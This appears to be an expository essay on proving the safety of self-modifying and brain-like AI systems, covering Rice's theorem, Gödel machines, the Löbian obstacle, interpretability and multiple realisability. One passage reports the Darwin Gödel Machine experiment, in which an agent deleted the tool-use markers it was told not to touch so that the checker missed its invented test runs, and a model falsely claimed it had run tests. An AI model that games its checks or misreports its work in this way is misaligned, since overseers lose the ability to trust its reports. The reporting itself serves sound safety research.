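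Let Φ be the modification step, a procedure that takes any program and returns the modified program. The theorem assumes that Φ's effect depends only on what a program computes, not on how its text is written. It also assumes that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never returns anything counts as unsafe and remains so. The proof reduces the question to Rice's theorem:

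1. Let Q be the property that Φ leaves a program's status unchanged, so that a safe program stays safe or an unsafe one stays unsafe.
2. Q depends only on what a program computes, because safety and the effect of Φ both do.
3. The program that never returns anything has Q, and the safe program that becomes unsafe lacks it. Q is therefore non-trivial.
4. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm decides Q for every program.

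This proof works, but it doesn't support the preprint's stronger conclusion that no algorithm can decide whether a system already known to be safe will remain safe. In the preprint's example, a program is safe if it returns an answer for every input, and the modification removes every answer except the one for input 0. This makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about all of them. The undecidable question is whether a program was safe before the modification.

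A different example does support the stronger conclusion for some modifications. A program with three instructions (stop, run T on I, and harm people) is safe because it stops at the first one. Deleting that instruction leaves the two-instruction program from Alfonseca and colleagues' argument, which is safe exactly when T never halts on I. No algorithm can therefore decide, for every safe program, whether it will remain safe after this modification.

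Restricting updates in advance avoids the difficulty. If the learning rule keeps w between −1 and 1, no update can make the system unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply when designers allow only a small, fixed set of modifications, though he regards the lost capacity for self-improvement as a drawback. He also claims that lasting certification is possible only once a system stops changing what it computes. But the restricted weight is a counterexample, since it can keep moving between −1 and 1 forever, changing the output, and y will never exceed 1.

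Gumbau Mezquita would not call such a system general, because he associates generality with unrestricted self-modification. The disagreement is about whether a useful general system needs unrestricted updates, which the theorem doesn't address.

A designer can try to renew a certificate before the change it is meant to cover, contrary to another objection in the preprint. Because Φ is computable, the designer can produce the modified program without running it and look for a proof. No method will find a proof in every case, but the designer can reject any modification for which the search fails.

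Another of its theorems shows a limit of testing. If a checker runs a finite number of tests on each version, there is always a sequence of versions that pass all their tests but violate the property on other inputs. For example, version t could behave correctly on inputs 0 to t and incorrectly on every later one. The preprint extends this to all verifiers that finish in finite time, arguing that they can inspect only a finite part of a system's behaviour. That argument applies to testing but not to proof, because a verifier can prove the property for infinitely many values of x at once by checking that the weight satisfies |w| ≤ 1.

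### Learning without a training phase

The developers of an ordinary network can train it, freeze the weights and then spend days verifying the result. A brain-like architecture learns while it acts, so it has no finished version to certify. Its weights may change before a verifier has finished checking them.

Combining verified regions with repeated checks might solve this. While the system learns inside one verified region, the verifier can work on the next. To keep up, the verifier needs regions wider than the distance the weights can move during one proof. If each update moves the weights by at most s, the system makes r updates a second, and a proof takes T seconds, that distance is s·r·T. With steps of 0.01, ten updates a second and a one-minute proof, the distance is 6, twelve times the initial margin in the example with y = w·x. The steps would have to be smaller than about 0.0008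 to fit within that margin. If the system reaches the edge of its region before the next proof is ready, it has to stop learning and wait. Once w reaches 1, waiting doesn't help because no further region in that direction is safe.

Developers could also bring back a training phase by letting a copy of the system learn during the day and installing the copy's weights overnight if they pass the check. Between updates, the system in use would have fixed weights and could adapt to new events only through its memory, so the proof would have to cover that memory. The design would also give up part of the continual learning that made it brain-like.

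Freezing only the last layer gives no guarantee if the earlier layers keep learning. Suppose the last layer computes y = 0.5·z, where z is a signal from the earlier layers that at first never exceeds 1, so y never exceeds 0.5. If learning later raises z to 3, y becomes 1.5 although the last layer hasn't changed. In a brain-like design, such signals come from the world-model, which keeps changing. The proof must either bound those changes or hold for every signal the world-model could send.

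## Whether a system can prove its own successor safe

An agent that can rewrite all of its code can also replace any checker that decides which rewrites to accept. Its successor, either a later version of itself or a new system it builds, may then work quite differently. One proposal is for the agent to prove each rewrite acceptable before making it, so that every successor inherits the guarantee. The agent would need a theory (a set of axioms and rules of inference) in which such proofs are possible.

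### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that rewrites any part of its own software once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Its memory initially holds a program for acting in the world, a program that searches for proofs, and a list of axioms. The axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory, what is known about the machine's surroundings, and its initial software. They also define the machine's utility, the quantity it should maximise, such as the expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

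The proof searcher tries out programs that write proofs, giving longer programs less time. These programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so no invalid step can get in. A rewrite then happens as follows:

1. One of these programs proposes new code and writes a proof about it.
2. The machine checks whether the proof ends in a "target theorem", which states that switching to the new code at time t₁ would give higher utility than continuing with the old code.
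3. If it does, and enough time remains before t₁, the machine sets a switch, waits until t₁ has passed, and hands control to the new code. The new code can overwrite the rest of the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proves that such a rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that making it now is better than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The target theorem already accounts for the chance of finding a better rewrite later, because continuing with the old code includes that chance.

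The optimality theorem assumes that someone can define the utility formally and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never imply a contradiction. Consistency is too weak, because a machine with consistent but false axioms could prove a false target theorem and make a harmful rewrite. For example, if arithmetic is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. The axioms need to be sound, meaning that everything they imply is true.

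A target theorem also establishes only that the new code is an improvement, not that it is safe. If a robot strikes people twice a year on average under its current code, new code that reduces this to once a year may be accepted. Schmidhuber allows utility functions that measure the worst case rather than the average, and a designer could give the lowest value to any history that contains the forbidden action. But the robot could still perform that action under its original code, before the first rewrite.

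Schmidhuber expects some target theorems to be easy to prove, for example that doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher is worthwhile. But a faster proof searcher finds rewrites sooner, which helps only if the rewrites are good. To prove that they will be good, the machine has to show that the target theorems it later derives from its own axioms will be true.

### The Löbian obstacle

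Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty of a system proving its own successor safe in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it produces successors that share its important properties.

Suppose an agent reasons in a theory T and acts only when T proves that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor with the same rule, which will face situations that the agent can't foresee. The natural argument for doing so is:

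1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. The successor will therefore take only safe actions.

The agent can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code. Line 2 is a claim about T, and T itself has to prove it because the agent acts only on proofs in T. Under Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only if T already proves P. The theorem applies to any theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms an algorithm can list.

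The derivation writes □P for "T proves P". It uses the fact that T can describe its own proofs, check them and combine them:

1. Assume that T proves □P → P.
2. Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P. In words, L means "if T proves L, then P".
3. T can now reason as follows. Suppose □L. Then T proves □L → P, because that is what L means. T also proves □L, because it can check the proof of L. Combining the two gives □P. So T proves □L → □P.
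4. From lines 1 and 3, T proves □L → P.
5. That is equivalent to L, so T proves L. Since T can check this proof, it also proves □L.
6. From lines 4 and 5, T proves P.

For example, let P be "swinging the arm into the marked space while someone stands there is safe", and suppose T proves that P is false. If T also proved □P → P, then by Löb's theorem it would prove P and be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore can't prove even that the successor will never find a proof that this swing is safe, so the agent has to refuse to build the successor, even though both follow the same rule.

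A proof in T that a machine is safe can be trusted if T is consistent, even if T isn't fully sound. Suppose T describes the machine exactly and proves that it never performs the forbidden action. If the machine did perform it at step 900, T could also prove that it did, because the first 900 steps can be computed within T, and T would then be inconsistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T can't prove its own consistency, so the obstacle remains.

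The obstacle arises only when the successor's safety depends on the truth of proofs it will find later. If the successor's code keeps a weight between −1 and 1, as in the earlier example, T can prove the resulting bound on the successor's output without any claim about T itself.

### Acting on the knowledge that a proof exists

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, found the same difficulty in simpler situations. Suppose an agent has an assistant that reasons in T and reports that it has proved A. The agent knows that A is provable, but not that A is true, so it has to fetch the proof and check every line.

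The designer could instead let the agent treat "A is provable" as permission for whatever A permits. This works for a single claim, but not for a claim about all future time. For example, a program might check at each step n whether n encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in T, and open a safe if it does. T can prove that for every n, there is a proof in T that the safe stays shut at step n. If n doesn't encode a proof of 0 = 1, T can verify this directly. If n does, T is inconsistent and proves everything. But T can't prove that the safe stays shut at every step, because that would prove its own consistency.

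Weaver adds the term "assertible" to the theory, for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. The axioms allow the step from A to "A is assertible", but not the reverse, and the step from "each instance is assertible" to "the general claim is assertible". The enlarged theory can prove that all its theorems are assertible. An agent that may act on "A is assertible" wherever it may act on A can therefore use the general claim about the safe. Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, the enlarged one never proves a false arithmetical sentence or proves that such a sentence is assertible.

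The drawback is that the theory doesn't contain the general principle "if A is assertible, then A", so the designer has to add a separate rule that permits action. *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (2025) explains that the principle would be circular, because it would justify proofs that might themselves rely on it.

Delegation remains harder because the agent has to approve every judgement its successor will ever make. Weaver's simplest answer is to let the successor prove theorems but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

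### Ways to approve a successor that acts

One solution is to use a series of theories. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ add the axioms that T₀ is sound, let T₂ add the axioms that T₁ is sound, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₈. Each successor reasons in a weaker theory than its predecessor, and after ten generations the agent reasoning in T₀ can't approve another agent of this kind. Starting with a higher theory allows more generations, but still only a finite number.

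Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper includes a construction by Benja Fallenstein that avoids this decline. Let κ be a whole number whose value the theory never specifies. The theory has an axiom that if κ is above 0 and the theory proves a claim about κ, then the claim is true of κ − 1. The agent takes an action only if the theory proves that it leads to no violation in the next κ steps, and its successor uses the same theory and rule. By the axiom, the successor's actions are safe for κ − 1 steps. If building the successor takes one safe step, that makes κ safe steps, so the agent can approve building it.

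The chain can continue indefinitely without any loss of strength, but each agent in it proves its successors safe only for κ steps. Someone outside the chain can conclude that they are safe for ever, because the proof works for every ordinary value of κ. The construction suits safety properties because any violation of one happens after a finite number of steps.

Weaver offers another endless chain, using numbers κ₁, κ₂, …, each greater than the next. Ordinary whole numbers can't descend forever, but any finite part of the list is consistent, so the whole list is too. The first agent has to prove only that its goal is "assertible that it is assertible…", repeated κ₁ times, and the next agent has one fewer repetition. Weaver grants that this solution, like those of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, is nonstandard, and thinks that is probably unavoidable unless the problem changes.

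A rule that allows an agent to build successors must allow only those that will obey the rule themselves, and no algorithm can identify all of them. Jilk considers a more practical rule that requires every successor to keep the original filter on its actions. This avoids judging the successor's reasoning, but the successor must have the same inputs and outputs as the original agent, with the same meanings. Jilk also notes that an algorithm may not be able to decide which actions count as installing the filter.

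### Trust in degrees

An agent might avoid the obstacle by trusting its successor highly but not completely. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noting in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't block agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents tile.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives a detailed model of this kind of trust. Its algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises them day by day. The probabilities act as prices for bets, and no efficiently computable betting strategy can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount. The algorithm therefore comes to trust its later probabilities. If it learns that it will later give a sentence a probability above 90%, its present probability for that sentence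 becomes at least about 90%. Its probability that T has no proof of a contradiction shorter than a given length also approaches 1, and that length can grow rapidly over time.

These results hold in the limit, with no guarantee of when the errors become small, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. They also concern beliefs rather than the choices that tiling is about. Demski and colleagues sketch tiling results for agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes one of their assumptions by letting the agent be somewhat wrong about what its later self will choose. The error carries over to the final result without growing, but for the agent to tile, the error must shrink to zero as the agent learns.

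High confidence that each successor is safe doesn't guarantee that every successor in a long chain will be. If each one independently has a 99.99% chance of being safe, the chance that 10,000 in a row are all safe is only about 37%. To keep the total risk small in an endless chain, the chance of failure has to keep falling from one generation to the next, for example by half each time.

### A verifier outside the system

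Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about the soundness of its own theory, but an outside verifier can use a stronger theory. Ordinary set theory proves that arithmetic is sound. An engineer who accepts set theory can therefore approve every agent in an endless chain at once, provided that each agent acts only when arithmetic proves the action safe. The definition of "safe" and the premises about the world must also be correct.

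Set theory can't prove its own soundness, so the engineer has to trust it without proof. A stronger theory could prove set theory sound, but that theory's soundness would also need proof. This is a small problem for a machine that people supervise. Mathematicians have used set theory for about a century without finding a contradiction, and a faulty sensor is much more likely to cause an accident. The problem is more serious if agents redesign themselves faster than people can check them, or adopt new theories that no outsider has examined.

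Even a verifier with a strong enough theory may lack the computing power to check a more capable successor. *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) proposes protocols in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. For example, a colour-blind person can test someone's claim that two wallets differ in colour by secretly either swapping them or leaving them in place, then asking whether they were swapped. A prover who can't see a difference has a 50% chance of guessing right each time, and less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds.

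Other protocols let a prover show how many solutions a logical formula has. For a fixed, finite-precision network, the claim that no input makes it violate a property can be expressed as the claim that a particular formula has no solutions. A verifier could check this claim even if it has no short written proof, although the prover's work may still grow exponentially. Carlson argues that each generation could check the next in this way, but calls the result a weak proof because the field has no precise definition of safety. The protocols also don't remove the Löbian obstacle, because confirming that T proves a claim doesn't establish that the claim is true.

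### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They argue that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice, because a new tool may help a programming agent in one setting and confuse it in another. Schmidhuber had written that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, humans cannot do much either. But people can at least try the rewrite and measure the result.

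The system starts with one agent, a Python program that uses the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has tools for running commands and editing files. The model's weights stay fixed, and the agent rewrites only the program around it. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent studies the records of its own test runs and proposes an improvement.
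3. It edits a copy of its code to produce a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks, and archives it if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which come from real software projects. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the best agent from a separate run scored 30.7%, up from 14.2% at the start. The system did worse when the researchers removed the archive or did not update the agent that made the changes. Two agents on the path to the best SWE-bench agent scored below their parents but had descendants that beat all earlier agents. The improvements also carried over to a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score rose from 19.0% to 59.5%.

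The agents could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Later work has loosened such limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task, so there is less opportunity to test a new version before it acts.

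The Huxley-Gödel Machine is an attempt to get closer to the original Gödel machine. It rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem from the work on this machine that, under certain assumptions, knowing this measure exactly would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. But the exact measure depends on descendants that nobody has built yet, so a working system has to estimate it.

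Zhang and colleagues ran all agents in isolated environments with time limits and found no evidence of malicious behaviour. In a separate experiment, however, one agent cheated. The language model sometimes wrote that it had run a test when it had not, and the researchers asked the system to stop this. The agent's code added markers to the record whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the scoring program counted this as an invented tool use.

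One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by partly solving the problem. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change the markers. The model could still invent tool use, but the scoring program could no longer detect it. The researchers had hidden the scoring program from the agents, and they found that such cheating was more common when the agents could see it.

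Zhang and colleagues had denied the agents access to the checker, but not to the evidence it relied on. Requiring a proof would not by itself have prevented an agent from removing the markers, because removing them raised the score. A Gödel machine with that score as its utility could have proved the same change useful.

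## One behaviour produced by many different circuits

A system and its successor can behave exactly alike while working quite differently inside, and so can two networks trained on the same examples or two animals of one species. A proof that one of them never takes the forbidden action may not cover the other, depending on what was proved.

Multiple realisability is the philosophical term for the idea that different physical arrangements can carry out the same function. A realisation is one arrangement, physical or numerical, that carries out a given computation. Hilary Putnam made multiple realisability famous in the 1960s with an argument about pain. An octopus can presumably feel pain, although its nervous system is very unlike a human's, so pain can't be a kind of human brain activity. Putnam proposed defining pain by its causes and effects, whatever system carries them out.

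The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing such a system: the problem it solves (computational), the steps and symbols it uses (algorithmic), and what it is made of (implementation). An electronic till and an abacus both add prices, so they match at the computational level. They differ at the algorithmic level, because the till works in binary and the abacus in tens, and at the implementation level, because they are made of different materials.

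A proof can concern any of these levels. "The total is never smaller than the largest price" holds for everything that adds prices correctly. "No digit is ever greater than 1" holds for the till but not for the abacus, and whether "the casing never gets hotter than 60 degrees" holds depends on the materials. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) recommend that researchers who want to borrow the brain's safer qualities work on all three levels. They expect that a detailed physical simulation of the brain is many years away, but warn that describing only the higher levels may leave out details that make the brain robust.

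### Twenty million versions of a lobster circuit

Some of the best evidence that very different circuits can do the same job comes from a small cluster of nerve cells that moves a lobster's stomach muscles. This cluster produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order about every 1.5 seconds. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely the circuit's parts must be set to produce this rhythm.

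They reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths and the other three any of six, ranging from no connection to one that almost fixes the receiving neuron's voltage. Two of the neurons came in five versions and the third in six. This gives 5⁴ × 6³ × 5 × 5 × 6 = 20,250,000 circuits, and they simulated every one.

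About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, with recordings from 99 lobsters. They kept only the circuits in which every feature lay within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average, which left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total. These included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses still covered the whole range of strengths. Even among circuits within 10% of a chosen circuit on all 15 features, most synapses varied over their full range.

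Unlike the others, the seventh synapse was almost always weak in the successful circuits. It was stronger than 3 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance) in only 0.1% of them, although the researchers had tried strengths up to 100. The same synapse is weak in real animals. So the rhythm does constrain the circuit, and almost 98% of the simulated circuits failed to produce it, but someone who knew only the rhythm could infer very little about most of the parts.

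These simplified models show that very different circuits can produce the rhythm, but they don't prove that lobsters have such circuits. Prinz and colleagues cite measurements in which the electrical properties of the same identified neuron differed severalfold between animals. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues drew on their own experiments and models to question the conclusion about real circuits. Later modelling has also found wide variation, though. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, seven of the 15 parameters ranged over more than 94% of their allowed values across a set of model circuits with closely matched timing.

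### Alike until the temperature rises

The simulated circuits agreed under one set of conditions, but that does not guarantee that they would agree under others. In 2012 Lamont Tang, Eve Marder and colleagues reported an experiment on real circuits of this kind, in which they removed the stomach ganglia from crabs and heated them. Between about 7 and 23 degrees Celsius, the neurons kept nearly the same relative timing in every animal. Above that range the timing varied much more between animals, and at extreme temperatures the rhythm broke down, though it returned when the ganglia were cooled.

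*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that a circuit has far more adjustable parameters than its output has features. Many settings must therefore produce the same output. Differences between these settings can stay hidden until something disturbs the circuit, such as a change in temperature or the chemicals that adjust neurons in a living animal. Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that fewer of their circuits might have passed if each had also needed to work with those chemicals present.

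A proof has to treat temperature as an input like any other. Two ganglia that keep the same rhythm at 11 degrees but behave differently at 30 compute different functions that agree over part of their input range. A proof about one applies to the other only within that part.

### Neurons that change roles while behaviour stays the same

A single brain can also change from one way of producing the same behaviour to another. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, trained five mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze. The reward was to the left if the walls at the start were white and to the right if they were black. After the mice had mastered the task, the researchers began to follow individual neurons in the parietal cortex, an area that links what an animal senses to what it does.

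On any one day, about 29% of the active neurons were informative, meaning that a program could predict the type of trial better than chance from that neuron's activity alone. Only about 2% of these neurons were informative on every day the researchers could identify them. As the weeks passed, the chance that a neuron informative on one day would be informative on a later one fell towards the level expected from random reshuffling. Neurons mostly gained or lost a preference for one type of trial, and fewer than 5% switched their preference to the other type. The mice performed about as well as before.

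The neurons contributed to the behaviour. In a separate group of mice, silencing the area reduced correct choices from about 85% to just above chance, although the silencing may have spread to neighbouring areas. The population's activity was also more stable than that of individual neurons. A fixed way of reading out all the neurons together still predicted the type of trial better than chance for more than a week.

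Suppose a safety proof for a brain-like machine relied on the premise that a particular neuron is active whenever the machine is about to turn left. An engineer might confirm the premise and find it false a month later, even though the machine's behaviour had not changed. A premise about the whole population of neurons might hold for longer, but a readout that is better than chance could still fail often, and the proof would need one that never fails.

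### Exact copies with different weights

One way to build a different artificial network that computes the same function is to reorder the units in a layer, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it. The next layer adds the same numbers in a different order, so the output stays the same. A layer of 50 units has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orderings.

Rescaling gives infinitely many more. For any positive number c, ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z). One can therefore multiply a unit's incoming weights and its constant by c, divide its outgoing weights by c, and leave the function unchanged. Applied to the second unit of the earlier example with c = ½, this turns

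y = ReLU(x) − ½·ReLU(2x)

into y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), from which anyone can see that the output is always 0. The equality is exact for ideal numbers, but a computer rounds its sums, and the rounding can depend on the order and size of the terms.

A proved limit on the output still holds after both changes, but a safeguard attached to a unit inside the network may fail. Suppose an engineer notices that unit 12 rises above 0.5 whenever a person stands near a robot, and connects it to a relay that cuts the motor at that level. Rescaling the unit with c = 0.1 doesn't change the network's outputs, but it makes the unit's signal ten times weaker. If the signal used to peak at 2, it now peaks at 0.2, so the relay never trips.

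Copies with identical outputs can also learn differently. Take the network y = w₂·w₁·x again, with outputs above 1 forbidden. The settings w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 1 and w₁ = 5, w₂ = 0.1 both give y = 0.5x. Now a trainer presents x = 1 and gives 0.6 as the right answer, so both copies are off by 0.1. Gradient descent, the usual learning rule, changes each weight by the learning rate times the error times the input times the other weight. With a learning rate of 0.3, the results are:

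| | Weights before | Output for x = 1 | Weights after | Output for x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.53 and 1.015 | 0.54 |
| Second copy | 5 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.003 and 0.25 | 1.25 |

The same small lesson is harmless for the first copy but makes the second produce a forbidden output. So for a system that keeps learning, "the same function" has to mean the same response to every history of inputs and lessons, not just the same responses at one moment.

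Networks from separate training runs are usually not exact copies, even when their test scores match. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google described image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The classifiers scored almost the same on ordinary test images, but their scores varied more on images degraded in certain ways, such as by pixelation. Like the crab circuits, they behaved similarly under the conditions they had been tuned for.

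### Many explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether an individual network has a single correct explanation of how it computes its function, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logical steps give this result. One method is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

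The researchers searched in two ways, which correspond to two common strategies in interpretability:

1. They looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85 that did so perfectly. For each circuit they then listed every consistent way to read its units as logical steps, and found 536 readings on average.
2. They started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behave like the algorithms' intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced an internal signal with the one from a different input and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, and both algorithms had some.

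As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one.

Méloux and colleagues concede that such toy networks differ drastically from large language models. They also note that a user may not need a unique explanation if the one at hand predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. A proof often doesn't need a unique explanation either. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues can use any explanation that leads to a tight enough bound. Non-uniqueness becomes a problem when the forbidden action is itself internal. If a rule forbids a network to compute "both inputs are 1" as an intermediate step, one perfect explanation may show a violation where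 another shows none.

### When the mapping does the work

The second search method depends on how freely the researcher may translate a network's signals into the steps of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the translation, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task. The theorem has five assumptions:

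1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different signals in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. In every layer, some setting of the signals leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to assign some to each step of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption explains much of the result. If every input leaves a distinct trace, a sufficiently complicated translation can in effect identify the input from its trace, work out the algorithm's output for that input, and choose signals that produce it. The translation then contains the algorithm, whether or not the network does.

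Sutter and colleagues found that computers can learn such translations in practice. They used Pythia, a family of language models, and a task in which the model completes a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". They compared the models with an algorithm that finds the repeated name and answers with the other. With a flexible translation, the match was perfect even for untrained models with random weights. Those models can't do the task, so this result isn't covered by the theorem, which assumes that they can. When the researchers allowed only linear translations, which do little more than rotate the signals, the match became close only as the model learned the task during training.

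The flexible translations had limits too. One matched poorly when the researchers tested it on names they had not used to fit it. In a different task, one of the three algorithms matched at most about half the time, which they attribute to the translation not being powerful enough. A simple translation that also works on new inputs is therefore better evidence than a complicated one that fits only old inputs. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, because that depends on how networks store information, which researchers are trying to find out.

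If a network perfectly matches an algorithm already known to be safe, and does so for every input, then the network is safe too, because the two always give the same output. A match over the inputs used in an experiment doesn't prove that their outputs will be the same for all other inputs.

### Putnam's rock

Putnam raised an extreme form of this problem decades earlier. By 1988 he had turned against the computational view of the mind he had helped to found, and he argued that every ordinary physical system open to outside influences realises every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them, like the lift controller.

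Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock's exact physical state is always changing and never repeats, so one can call its states in the first minute s₁, those in the second minute s₂, and so on up to s₇. If an automaton alternates between two states, A and B, one can let A stand for s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and B for s₂, s₄ or s₆. The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, exactly as the automaton should. The same method works for any automaton without inputs.

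Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's mapping reproduces only a trace, the list of states from a single run, and that the mapping must also hold in circumstances that did not occur. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to move to B whenever it was in A, however it had got there. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that the mapping doesn't include. An automaton may also have rules for states that were not reached in those seven minutes, and nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

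The lift shows why a safety proof needs the stronger condition. Suppose a faulty controller starts the motor without checking the door. On a day when nobody presses the call button while the door is open, it goes through exactly the same sequence of states, or trace, as the correct controller. But if someone had pressed the button with the door open, only the correct controller would have kept the lift still. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002), a rejoinder to Chalmers, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, namely that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton as it runs a program. Matching a trace may be enough for Bishop's argument about minds, but it isn't enough to prove that a machine will never do something.

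Chalmers then showed that his own condition is easier to meet than it seems. One machine might output 0 for every number it receives, while another tests whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine is given a recorder that stores all its inputs and a dial with many positions, each history of inputs leaves it in a distinct state, and one can map that state to the one the prime-testing machine would have reached. The mapping holds for every possible input, so by the simple definition the first machine tests for primes.

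Sutter and colleagues found something similar in networks, where the distinct trace of each input serves as the recorder. To rule out such cases, Chalmers described a machine's state as a list of parts that can vary independently, and required each part to correspond to its own region of the physical system. Far fewer systems then count as implementing the machine. Interpretability researchers impose a similar restriction when they allow only linear translations, but they have to justify it for each network.

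### Which proofs carry over

The two zero-printing machines also make the limits of a proof easy to see. "This machine never outputs 1" is true of both, and a proof of it for their common function covers both. "This machine never works out whether a number is prime" is presumably true of only one of them. In general, let X be the set of inputs that the premises allow. If

f(x) is never forbidden for any x in X, and g(x) = f(x) for every x in X,

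then g(x) is never forbidden either. Nothing about the insides of f or g enters the argument. If the machines have a memory or go on learning, x must stand for the whole history of inputs, and both machines must start in the states from which they respond alike.

The outputs must also include everything the specification covers. If the forbidden action is exposing a secret in memory, as in Fox's example, the memory's contents must count as an output. Two machines that return the same answers may then compute different functions.

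Agreement on a sample of inputs doesn't satisfy the second condition. If two of Gross and colleagues' small transformers differ on only one of their 16.8 million possible inputs, a comparison on a million inputs picked at random will miss that input about 94% of the time. One of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks did disagree with the table of advice it replaced, so a proof about the table would not have covered the network.

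A proof that one network's output stays within a limit can carry over to a second network that behaves slightly differently, if someone can prove how far apart their outputs can be. A verifier can combine the two into a single network that gives both the same input and subtracts one output from the other, then bound the difference over all allowed inputs. If the first network's output never exceeds 0.8 and the second's never differs from it by more than 0.15, the second's output stays below a limit of 1.

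The same reasoning can extend to all future time. On an even floor, the proof for the robot in the corridor requires only that each correction be at most 0.1 metres. If the old controller's corrections never exceed 0.05 metres, the builders can replace it with any controller whose corrections provably differ from the old ones by at most 0.05 metres at every position in the corridor. The robot will still never cross the line, even if the new controller has more layers, different weights or units that nobody can interpret.

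## Stating the forbidden action as an output, an intention or a consequence

A proof about one network's outputs covers any other network with the same outputs, however different their circuits. But this helps only if someone can define the forbidden action in terms of outputs. "Never kill a human" could mean that the machine never sends certain signals to its motors, that it never intends to kill, or that nobody ever dies because of it. These are three different claims, and a machine can violate any one of them without violating the others. Suppose a hospital robot carries medicines to patients, and a rule forbids it to swing its arm at full speed:

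| What happens | Forbidden signal? | Intention to kill? | Death? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot swings its arm at full speed in an empty storeroom | Yes | No | No |
| It brings a patient a drug that it predicts will be fatal, but a nurse takes the drug away | No | Yes | No |
| It brings a drug that the pharmacist has mislabelled, and the patient dies | No | No | Yes |

### Killing as a forbidden signal

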